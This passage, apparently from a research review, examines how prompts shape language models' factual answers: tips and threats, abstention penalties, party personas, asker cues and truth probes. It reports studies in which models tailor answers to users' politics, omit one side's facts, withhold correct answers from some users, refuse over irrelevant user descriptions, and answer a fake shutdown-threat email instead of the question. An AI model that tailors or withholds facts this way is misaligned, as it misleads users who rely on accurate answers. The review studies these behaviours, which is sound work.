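Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better when threatened. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested threats and tips on five models from Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. They used 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered each question 25 times with no added text and 25 times with each of eight additions. Two additions offered a tip of either $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Others were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy.

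None of the additions to the prompt had a meaningful effect overall. Testing five models with eight additions gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and 10 on the engineering questions, and all but one of these involved the two Gemini models. A story about a mother's cancer treatment, with a billion-dollar reward, raised one Gemini model's engineering score by nearly 10 points. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered both Gemini models' scores because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

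The additions seemed to matter much more on single questions, where accuracy rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt's effect on a given question is unpredictable. Chance may explain much of this variation. With 25 trials per prompt, the difference between two prompts on one question has a standard error of up to 14 points, and the largest of several thousand such differences would be big even if the wording had no effect. A researcher who finds a few political questions on which offering a tip seems to reveal the right answer should therefore ask them again, with fresh samples, before drawing a conclusion.

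The models in this study are now old, but newer ones gave the same result. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. They promised 50 cents per correct answer in some prompts and stated in others that there was no compensation. In half of each kind, they also told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% in all four versions, and 68.5% with a neutral prompt. All five versions included a request to solve the tasks as accurately as possible, so the experiment shows that promising money adds nothing to a plain request, but it can't show how the request itself affects accuracy.

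Neither study measured partisan gaps, and their results may not carry over to political questions. No answer to a chemistry problem flatters a party, so the satisfaction from cheering (*c* in the survey formula) is zero. A respondent who gets no satisfaction from cheering picks the answer she thinks is more likely, whatever the payment, so money can help only by making her try harder. These experiments show that promising models money doesn't make them more capable, but they don't test whether it would restore a correct answer that a persona had displaced.

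Belotti and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a model can't adjust its effort, because each query runs a fixed computation. That is too strong for models that reason before answering, since they can vary how much reasoning they write. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that text can change how well models perform, but that promising them things does not. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, to find out which outcomes each model ranked highly. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

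Language-model judges preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome to the one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the same as chance. The effect was not reliable in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. When Zhou and Ackerman instead stressed the importance of performing well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. These results concern writing quality rather than factual accuracy, but they are a good reason to ask a model plainly for accuracy rather than promise it a highly ranked outcome.

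Promises change how a model describes itself. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues told five models that completing a task would earn $1,000. The models then rated their motivation higher and chose the paid task more often, but their performance did not improve consistently. We would expect this if the promise makes the model write like a keen worker, because keenness adds no knowledge. Raising the amount doesn't necessarily help either. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the hypothetical payments in a set of economic choices by 10, 100 and 1,000, and Qwen, a Chinese model, chose less consistently as the payments grew.

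### Permission to say "I don't know"

The partisan gap in the surveys narrowed most when respondents could also earn money for "don't know". With a model, the researcher can state a scoring rule in the prompt. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that gives an answer with probability *p* of being correct expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*), so answering is worthwhile only if

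*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

The required confidence is 50% for λ = 1 and about 99% for λ = 100.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models of the time rules like this on mathematical, medical and scientific questions, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically said "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Small open models can instead abstain on most questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four such models on trivia questions. Adding one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have increased the rate, but the rate fell by less than a percentage point.

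When Moon's prompt forbade abstaining, the same models answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly. The added line must have suppressed many correct answers as well as wrong ones. Moon also tried stating the probability that an answer was correct, so that the model only had to compare it with the threshold, but the threshold still made almost no difference.

For the Mechanical Turk workers, "don't know" was a fairly good sign of ignorance, because money was at stake. The same inference doesn't work for these models, because their rate of "I don't know" depends heavily on how the prompt offers the option and barely at all on the stakes. A "don't know" option is still worth including because it separates guesses from errors, but its wording must be the same in every condition.

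### A real reward

Mohamadi and colleagues also used the scoring rule as a reward to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with different values of λ.

| Mathematics problems, after training | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 89% | about 63% |
| Wrong | 11.4% | 2.75% |
| "I don't know" | near zero | 34.4% |

Training eliminated most of the wrong answers, which stating the penalties had failed to do, but it also eliminated many correct ones because the model learned to abstain. A lower penalty of λ = 1 kept the share of correct answers at 87.6% and reduced wrong answers to 6.25%. In another experiment, on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 never answered.

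In a test of partisan answers, a high penalty for wrong answers would have the same weakness as paying people for "don't know", since the two personas might converge because both had learned to abstain. It would be better to reward correct answers and penalize wrong ones only slightly or not at all. It would also be better to train a comparison model on the same facts but reward it for something irrelevant, such as keeping to a format. If the partisan gap shrinks only in the model rewarded for accuracy, practice at answering questions can't explain the change.

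The habit would also have to transfer from subjects like chemistry to questions about unemployment asked under a Republican persona. Mohamadi and colleagues found that it transferred from one set of medical questions to another, which is a much smaller change. If the training includes personas, the model may learn to drop them whenever a question is factual. The gap would then shrink, but the researcher would have trained the model to ignore the persona and would not learn how the persona had affected its answers. Researchers have tried related honesty prompts and honesty training on models that censor known facts, but apparently not on partisan gaps.

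### Rerunning studies of motivated reasoning

Researchers have long used accuracy prompts to study motivated reasoning, the tendency to process information in a way that leads to a preferred conclusion. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political experiments from 2013 to 2016 on ten models from five companies. In one experiment, people read about a 2007 energy law and rated their support for it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, which should encourage loyalty, while others expected to justify their opinion, which should encourage accuracy. The other three experiments covered subjects such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts, and varied party endorsements, the strength of arguments or warnings about politicised science.

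Pate and colleagues gave the models the original materials, mostly without a persona, and tested whether the conditions that raised support among people also raised it among models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs of conditions that people and the model rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The values ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three were both positive and statistically significant.

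Many of the comparisons were impossible because, in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model failed to give a usable answer more than 10% of the time in at least one condition. The failures depended on the motivational text. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt encouraged party loyalty, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku failed mainly when there was no motivational text. An accuracy prompt can therefore change which questions the model answers, and a researcher who drops the refusals could mistake this for a change in the answers themselves. Asking the models to reason before giving a rating removed most of the refusals, but the models still did not behave like people.

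These results are weak evidence about what accuracy prompts do to a partisan model. A model without a persona has no party, so it has little to draw on when asked to justify its party affiliation. Pate and colleagues reran the fracking experiment on some of the models with detailed personas that included party, and the correlations with human results were still below 0.24. But that experiment has only 12 conditions, and without personas the models had expressed support in nearly all of them, which left little variation to compare. In the original energy experiment, the accuracy instruction hadn't changed people's opinions either. All four experiments measured opinions or ratings of arguments, not partisan gaps in factual answers.

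### Crossing personas with accuracy prompts

The direct test is to give a model a party persona and ask it about known facts, with and without a prompt asking for accuracy. No published study appears to have done this with the necessary controls. The closest is *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), in which Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea had groups of four model agents, all Democrats or all Republicans, judge whether political claims were true. The agents gave a first verdict, argued with one another and then gave a final one. Some groups also received an "accuracy nudge", a prompt to reflect on their answers.

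| Final verdicts correct | Democrats | Democrats, nudge | Republicans | Republicans, nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.8% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44.4% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.0% | 52.0% | 39.0% | 46.0% |

The nudge improved accuracy for both parties in all three models. The difference in accuracy between the parties shrank slightly for Llama and grew for the other two. This difference does not measure the partisan gap, because Borah and colleagues did not separate claims by which party a wrong verdict would please. Two personas could be equally accurate while making opposite errors. Without the nudge, two of the models did worse than a coin toss, so it is doubtful that they knew the facts. The study also had no placebo prompt, and a second look at a claim might improve the verdict even if the prompt does not mention accuracy.

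A fuller experiment would combine three personas (none, Democratic and Republican) with three kinds of added text (none, a placebo and an accuracy prompt), which makes nine conditions. The model would answer the same questions in all nine, each in a fresh conversation. The questions would be about known facts, balanced between the parties, with non-political questions as controls. The model could always answer "I don't know". Web search would be off, because an accuracy prompt might lead the model to use it.

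The placebo is necessary because any text between the persona and the question might weaken the persona. It should match the accuracy prompt in length, position and tone without mentioning correctness. If the accuracy prompt is "Please make sure that every figure you give is correct", the placebo could be "Please make sure that every figure you give is in numerals". If the prompt promises a reward, Belotti and colleagues' statement that there is no compensation can serve as the placebo.

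Friendly wording can itself affect a model's answers. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that emotional additions changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 2% or less, but that encouraging remarks written by the model itself made its feedback on people's work more positive. They tested only this model and ran no significance tests. Using several wordings of both the accuracy prompt and the placebo would still guard against effects specific to one wording.

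The prompt can ask for the figure in official statistics, which makes clear that the answer should be accurate, rather than the portrayal of the persona. A second prompt that asks for the most accurate portrayal of a typical Republican is also useful. If the partisan gap narrows with the first prompt and widens with the second, the model is probably treating the persona as a role to play.

### Reading a gap that shrinks

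The effect of the accuracy prompt is the difference between the accuracy and placebo conditions. The following invented results are for a Republican persona on questions where the false answer favours Republicans. Suppose that on questions where the false answer hurts Republicans, the persona's error rate is 8% in every condition.

| | No added text | Placebo | Accuracy prompt, result A | Accuracy prompt, result B |
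|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 64% | 85% | 63% |
| False | 35% | 31% | 10% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 5% | 5% | 5% | 27% |

The placebo alone removes 4 points of false answers, so comparing the accuracy prompt with the plain persona would overstate the effect of asking for accuracy by that amount. In both results, the accuracy prompt reduces the congenial error difference from 23 points to 2. In result A, nearly all of the false answers it removes become correct, which shows that the model could still retrieve these facts with the persona in its prompt. This makes it more likely that the false answers were overrides. In result B, they become "I don't know", so the prompt may only have made the model more cautious.

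Even result A could occur because the accuracy prompt hints that the asker is liberal. Such a hint would increase correct answers where the truth favours Democrats, as it does for every question in the table. The Democratic persona can be used to check for this. Its false answers favour Democrats, so a push towards liberal answers would make them more common, while a real effect of asking for accuracy would make them rarer. Bullock and Lenz ran a similar check on the survey experiments.

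The prompt could also have produced result A by making the model stop playing a Republican and answer as it would with no persona. Its earlier answers could still count as overrides, but they would show only that the model can follow an instruction to play a partisan, and would give little evidence of how it answers without one.

### Why an unchanged gap proves little

The accuracy prompt may instead leave the partisan gap unchanged. If a paid survey respondent sticks to her answer, that is some evidence that she sincerely believes it, because she gave up money to do so, but a model gives up nothing. If the promised payment leaves *I* in the survey formula at zero, the gap will stay the same whether the model represents the false answer as true or as almost certainly false.

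A plain request can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. The model may give the persona instruction priority, or interpret accuracy as portraying the persona faithfully. Preference training may have reinforced a false answer so strongly that a sentence in the prompt doesn't change it, even though the activations still encode the correct figure. Mohamadi and colleagues' models sometimes reasoned about their uncertainty and then answered despite the stated penalty. A real effect could also be too small to detect, since a change in the gap combines the sampling error of two measurements.

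Researchers can check whether the accuracy prompt is strong enough by testing it on false answers whose cause is known. They can give the model a non-political persona that gets facts wrong on purpose, such as a prankster who misstates the capitals of countries, and add the same prompt. If the model keeps naming the wrong capitals, the prompt is too weak to bring out knowledge the model certainly has, so its failure to correct the unemployment figures doesn't show whether those errors are sincere. If the prompt corrects the capitals but not the unemployment figures, sincere error becomes somewhat more plausible, though the party persona may be harder to override than the prankster.

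## Changing who answers and who asks

A researcher can ask a model the same factual question twice, change only an identity mentioned in the prompt, and compare the answers. Survey researchers can't do this with people, because Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, religion and the news they read, and nobody can take the survey once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. With a model, the respondent stays the same, so a reliable difference must come from the change in the prompt.

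The partisan gap is the average difference between the answers a model gives when assigned a Democratic persona and a Republican one. It can be calculated the same way when the prompt describes the asker's identity instead. The model should also answer with no identity in the prompt, to show whether the Democratic text, the Republican text or both moved the answers. A non-political identity, such as a birdwatcher, is also useful because any description of a person might change the answers.

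### Whose identity it is

A prompt can give an identity to the model or to the person asking, and it can also include the asker's opinion. These changes look similar, but a false answer means something different in each case.

| Added text | Example | What a false answer might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | "You are a strong Democrat." | The model is portraying the role |
| Asker cue | "I am a strong Democrat." | The model is accommodating what such a person might want to hear |
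| Stated opinion | "I think unemployment rose under Reagan." | The model is deferring to the claim, or treating it as evidence |

A persona prompt gives the model an instruction, an asker cue only describes the audience, and a stated opinion adds a claim about the world, which can be reasonable to take seriously. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) notes that following a user's belief improves accuracy when the belief is correct. Earlier researchers called this "progressive sycophancy" and called a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one "regressive sycophancy". Only a regressive change can be an override, so an experiment with stated opinions needs both true and false ones. A model that follows both equally often is deferring to the user, regardless of its own political leaning.

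Common tests combine the user's politics with a stated opinion. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 political questions from a set that Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2023, with 141 conservative and 159 liberal user profiles. Each profile also expresses an opinion, and the model counts as sycophantic if it picks the matching answer. A high score doesn't show whether the model responded to the user's politics or to the opinion.

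*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) gave six commercial models 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties. The prompts gave the name and party of a leading politician, either as the user ("I am") or as the role the model should play ("You are"). When the prompt named the conservative leader, GPT-4o's agreement with the conservative parties rose by over 24%, Command R+'s by over 12% and Claude 3 Sonnet's by only about 2%. The two forms of introduction produced almost the same patterns of answers, so the choice between them may affect a model's answers less than a reader would expect.

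Batzner and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't call these shifts sycophancy, which implies flattery. They prefer "persona-based steerability", a tendency to move towards the documented positions of whoever the prompt describes. Their caution about motives is sensible, but the result doesn't show that accommodation and role-play work the same way. Few users are leaders of parliamentary groups, so a model may well treat "I am" followed by a famous politician's name as the start of a role-play. An asker cue is safer if it describes an ordinary person making an ordinary request, such as "I'm a Republican preparing a talk. What was the unemployment rate in 1988?"

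### A conservative asker

Törnberg and Schimmel used cues about the asker to find out how much of the left-leaning bias measured in models depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026, they collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test (62 statements), the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz (25 questions) and Pew's American Trends Panel opinion surveys (1,540 questions).

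They first asked every question without saying who was asking. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, adding a sentence that identified the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The other identities were a progressive Democrat, a university researcher auditing AI, and researchers at a progressive and a conservative think tank.

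For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each answer was from the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. This distance is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution of answers into another. Suppose a question has four ordered options and the model picks the second. If Democrats split evenly between the first two options, half the weight on the model's answer has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5 steps. If Republicans split evenly between the last two, half has to move one step and half two, so the distance is 1.5. Dividing by the maximum of three steps gives 0.17 for Democrats and 0.5 for Republicans, so the model's answer is closer to the Democrats'.

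When the prompt gave no identity, all six models leaned left on all three instruments, and their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the 500 divisive questions. When the asker was a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points, and five of the six models also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. The share of answers closer to Democrats' rose only to 85–93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat, and changed by at most 5 points when the asker was a university auditor.

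The average shift towards the asker's party, measured by distance, was 0.081 for the conservative asker and 0.010 for the progressive one, which gives the headline figure of an eightfold asymmetry. The direction of the asymmetry is reliable, since all six models show it, but the size of the ratio is not. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four answers per question, the progressive asker's effect on the distance from Democrats was zero, while the conservative asker's was 0.15. The ratio can take almost any value when its denominator is so close to zero, and in another of their analyses it was 13.

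The sentence about the conservative Republican is also slightly ambiguous, because a model could read it as a request to answer like one. The prompts about think-tank researchers are less ambiguous. They produced the same lopsided pattern with smaller shifts, which suggests that at least part of the effect is a response to the audience.

### Is the default asker a liberal?

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the asymmetry to a ceiling effect, in which the models' answers without an identity are already so close to Democrats' that a progressive asker has little room to move them further left. As evidence for this over the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues, they report that models with a stronger left lean at baseline moved further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). They argue that a model with firm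 left-wing views should have moved less for the conservative asker.

The ceiling is plausible, but these correlations add little support for accommodation. With six models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.98. The baseline is also part of both quantities being correlated. If one model starts at −10 on some left–right scale and another at −4, and both end at +5 with the conservative asker, the model that started further left has moved more, by 15 points compared with 9. This would happen whether the models were accommodating a conservative reader or treating the sentence as an instruction to write like a conservative and following it completely.

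A ceiling also doesn't explain why the models start near it. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume by default that the asker wants left-leaning answers. Their main evidence is that, when asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models chose the one Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. But if training has made the liberal answer a model's most likely output, the model might also give that answer when asked what someone else wants to hear.

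Other results in the same paper fit less well with the idea that the lean comes mostly from picturing a liberal academic. When the models described the unidentified asker in their own words, 94% of descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But the asker's average perceived ideology was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. If the idea were right, replacing the academic with someone else should also remove much of the lean. On the 30 most divisive questions, introducing the user as a retiree filling in a survey moved answers away from Democrats by only 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican.

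The models clearly adjust to a conservative asker, but we don't know how much of their usual lean is an adjustment to an imagined liberal. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers without any information about the user most resembled its answers to left-leaning users. That could be because ChatGPT leans left itself or because it adjusts to a user it assumes is liberal.

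Newer models still adapt to the asker's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put survey questions from the United States, Britain and Australia to ten models, and gave most of the models user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and failed more often for conservative users, so dropping the missing answers could bias a comparison.

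A question's wording can also reveal the asker's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", without changing the underlying question. This reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. An experiment that tests how models respond to cues about the asker therefore needs questions worded in terms both parties would use.

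### Separating identity from opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the asker's identity and opinion independently in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas on subjects such as the minimum wage and paired each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, a city's higher minimum wage raised low-wage workers' hourly earnings by 20%, but 12% of small businesses moved away. Thirteen models commented on the news items, which were shown alone or with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three judge models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

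The group description alone moved all 13 models towards the politics it suggested. For each model, Fu and colleagues calculated how much its comments differed between right-leaning and left-leaning users, and between right-leaning and left-leaning opinions.

| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

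Kimi-K2.5's answers moved strongly towards the user's group but away from the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, rankings by response to identity and by response to opinion had a correlation of −0.76, so the models that responded most to one tended to respond least to the other. A test using only stated opinions would have made Kimi-K2.5 look hard to sway.

With both signals present, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points depending on the model, well below the sum of the separate shifts (6.6 to 10.5). Fu and colleagues found this sub-additive effect whether or not the opinion was typical of the group. The bounded scale may explain some of it, since a comment already at +8 can't move much further right. When the signals conflicted, the comments sometimes shifted toward the identity rather than the opinion. Two of the models gave a "Committed Conservative" who argued for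 the left-leaning side comments almost 7 points further right than the baseline.

A group description also left fewer visible signs in the text than a stated opinion did. It raised the share of comments that omitted one side's facts or arguments from 9% to 20%, while a stated opinion raised it to 28%. A reader might not notice that a comment has been tailored to their politics.

The identity condition, however, includes more than the user's identity. The description of "Faith and Flag Conservatives" mentions their restrictive views on abortion, their preference for military strength over diplomacy and their support for Donald Trump. The prompt also presents the task as an analysis for this user, which a model could reasonably take as a request to tailor the analysis. The judges agreed less when both signals were present, so the results for conflicting signals are less reliable than the others.

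Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models political personas of their own. The personas changed the models' starting positions but barely affected how far the user could move them, explaining at most 1.3% of the variation in that shift. Persona prompts and cues about who is asking can therefore have largely separate effects, and a model that plays its role well may still accommodate the user.

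### When the question has a right answer

Nearly all of these questions are about opinions or policy judgements, so the answers show that models accommodate people but can't show that models override what they internally represent as true. For example, a model could change its view on every policy for a conservative asker and still give everyone the same unemployment rate.

Most of the research on factual questions involves askers whose party isn't stated. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' accuracy on five sets of factual questions with and without a description of the user before each question. Some descriptions were relevant to the question, such as a trainee in biology asking about a biologist, and others were irrelevant. Irrelevant descriptions cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 40% to 18% on biomedical questions and from 88% to 60% on trivia. The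 later Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 53% to 44% on the biomedical questions and stayed at about 92% on trivia.

Few of these drops resemble overrides, although in a sense they are suppressed knowledge. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an irrelevant description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them the response was that the model didn't know, and in 206 it was a refusal because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model correctly named the inventor of the hovercraft when there was no description, but its response to a professional swimmer was that it had no relevant knowledge about him. In 35 cases the model answered as if it were the user, for example as an orthodontist who couldn't be expected to know about rivers.

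*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) defines withheld information as a correct answer that a model gives to some users but not to others. This is a convenient sign of latent knowledge because the model has supplied the right answer. The definition doesn't separate false answers from refusals, so a researcher looking for overrides has to count the two separately. The test also needs a non-political user description as a control. If describing the user as a birdwatcher lowers accuracy on unemployment figures as much as describing the user as a Republican does, the Republican's politics probably aren't responsible for the drop.

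Akpinar and colleagues' main results all come from prompts that told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. Without that instruction, irrelevant descriptions of the asker changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on one set of short factual questions by 22% relative to its usual level, compared with 0.3% with the instruction. The weaker Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy still changed by 58% with the instruction. A general instruction can therefore remove most of the asker's influence on factual accuracy in some models, but researchers have not yet shown whether this holds for partisan askers.

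*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* comes closer to politics. It reports that two models gave women more liberal answers than men on politicised factual questions, but it doesn't establish that the models knew the correct answers. A better test would use Fu and colleagues' design with known facts. The asker would be a Democrat, a Republican or neither, and would assert the true answer, the false answer or nothing. If the model repeats false claims about unemployment equally often for all three askers, it is deferring to the claim. If it gives the false answer to a Democrat who has asserted nothing, and only where that answer favours Democrats, it is much more likely to be accommodating the asker's party.

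### Partisans and caricatures of partisans

A model prompted to adopt a Republican persona might answer as Republicans do, or as other people imagine they do. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) call the first deep binding and the second shallow binding. They distinguish the two with questions that partisans are known to get wrong. For example, Democrats and Republicans both exaggerate how extremely the other side rates the two parties. A persona that reproduces real partisans should exaggerate by about the same amount.

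Kang and colleagues compared personas based on short descriptions with personas based on long life stories. To produce each story, they had a language model answer open-ended interview questions as one fictional person, while another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. They tested the personas mainly on open models that had not gone through preference training. The table shows how much Republicans exaggerated the other side's ratings. Zero means no exaggeration on average, and a negative number means the persona understated the ratings.

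| | Short list of traits | Long life story |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.50 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.77 | 1.01 |
| Real Republicans | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Given a short list of traits, one model's simulated Republicans exaggerated almost four times as much as real Republicans, while another model's erred in the opposite direction. Life stories usually brought the answers closer to those of real partisans, though Qwen2-72B still exaggerated more than twice as much as they did. A more elaborate GPT-4o system came close to the average hostility between real partisans, but its personas agreed with one another too much. Its parties differed by about 3.7 standard deviations, compared with about 2.2 among people.

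These questions concern what partisans think of each other, and the results may not carry over to economic statistics. But they give reason to distrust a partisan gap produced by a one-line persona, as does work on other subjects. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) compared party personas with real partisans on six questions about environmentally friendly consumption. Real Democrats and Republicans averaged 4.15 and 3.73 on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.42. The personas averaged 4.58 and 3.08, a gap of 1.50, about three and a half times as wide.

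*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested how well 18 models predicted real respondents' answers to 30 policy questions. The models relied heavily on the respondent's party and did worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Reordering the facts about a respondent could change estimates of overall public opinion by more than 10 percentage points. An experiment with personas should therefore vary the order of the details as well as their wording.

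Survey data can show how far a persona departs from real partisans on the test questions. If 40% of Democrats gave a false answer in a survey and a Democratic persona gives it 95% of the time, the model is exaggerating how often Democrats give that answer. If both rates are 40%, the model may be simulating Democrats well. The comparison doesn't show how the model would answer without the persona in either case.

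### When a false answer is obedience

A persona prompt changes what counts as a good answer. A model asked to write lines for a flat-earther will write that the Earth is flat, but this doesn't show that it favors flat-earthers and is hiding what it knows about the Earth's shape.

A false answer from a partisan persona is very weak evidence that training has made the model tend to put a party's answer ahead of the truth, even if the answer meets the definition of an override. The evidence is no stronger when both personas make errors that favor their own party, because a model that follows instructions well would do the same. Testing whether the persona also changes the model's internal representation of the fact requires looking at activations.

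Some changes to the prompt can make obedience a more or less likely explanation. One is to ask in the third person: "What would a strong Democrat have said about unemployment in 1988?" If the model gives the same false answers at the same rates as the persona did, we learn little from the persona's answers beyond how the model pictures Democrats. Another is to give the persona a reason to know the fact, such as by making her a Democratic labour economist. If the false answers disappear, the model was probably portraying an uninformed voter. If they remain, it is either caricaturing Democrats or favouring the party's answer in a way the role doesn't require.

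The most useful change is to give the political identity to the asker instead of the model. The prompt "I'm a strong Democrat. What was the unemployment rate in 1980 and in 1988?" doesn't tell the model to play a role, and a Democrat preparing for a debate would want the right figures. If the model reports a rise to this person but correctly reports a fall to someone who mentions no party, following instructions is a poor explanation for the difference. The researcher would still have to rule out that the model was answering as if it were the asker, as it did with the orthodontist. The same pattern would also have to appear on many questions, including ones where the false answer is the one Republicans would prefer.

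## Training a truth probe and checking what it reads

To test whether a model still represents the correct answer while it gives a false one, researchers train a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Showing that the probe responds to truth is much harder than training it, which takes little effort, because many other properties of a sentence correlate with truth.

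### From statements to a direction

Training starts with statements whose truth or falsehood is undisputed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" both correctly and incorrectly. Because the true and false statements share a template and a topic, a classifier can't tell them apart by style or subject. Marks and Tegmark kept to facts that were very likely encoded in their models, since a probe can't find a distinction that the model doesn't represent.

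The researcher then runs the model on each statement and records the activations at one layer and one position in the text, usually the last word or the full stop. These models pass information only from earlier words to later ones, so in "The city of Paris is in France", the activations at "city" can't reflect the name of the country.

Marks and Tegmark tested this choice by giving a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asking it to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then replaced the activations at a single position and layer with those from the same statement with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the output moved towards "TRUE". Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the point where the model gives its verdict. The end of the statement is the natural place to look for a representation of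 whether the whole statement is true.

To choose a layer, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) compared the distance between true and false statements with the variation within each group. This ratio was highest at layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

Write *h* for the activations of one statement and *μ* for their average over the training statements. A logistic regression probe, in the form used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gives the probability that the statement is true as

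*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*h* − *μ*))).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Training adjusts the weights *w* until the probabilities match the true and false labels as closely as possible. The weights form a direction in activation space, and a statement's score is its position along that direction.

The other common method needs no fitting. It takes the average activations of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

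*θ* = *μ*<sub>true</sub> − *μ*<sub>false</sub>.

The score is then *θ* · (*h* − *μ*), and the same logistic function turns it into a probability.

When each statement is represented by thousands of numbers and the training set has perhaps a thousand statements, many different directions will perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones. Accuracy on the training statements is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and even new statements from the same template are an easy test. Bürger and colleagues trained on all but one of their topics, using the same number of statements from each, and tested on the topic they had left out.

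The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

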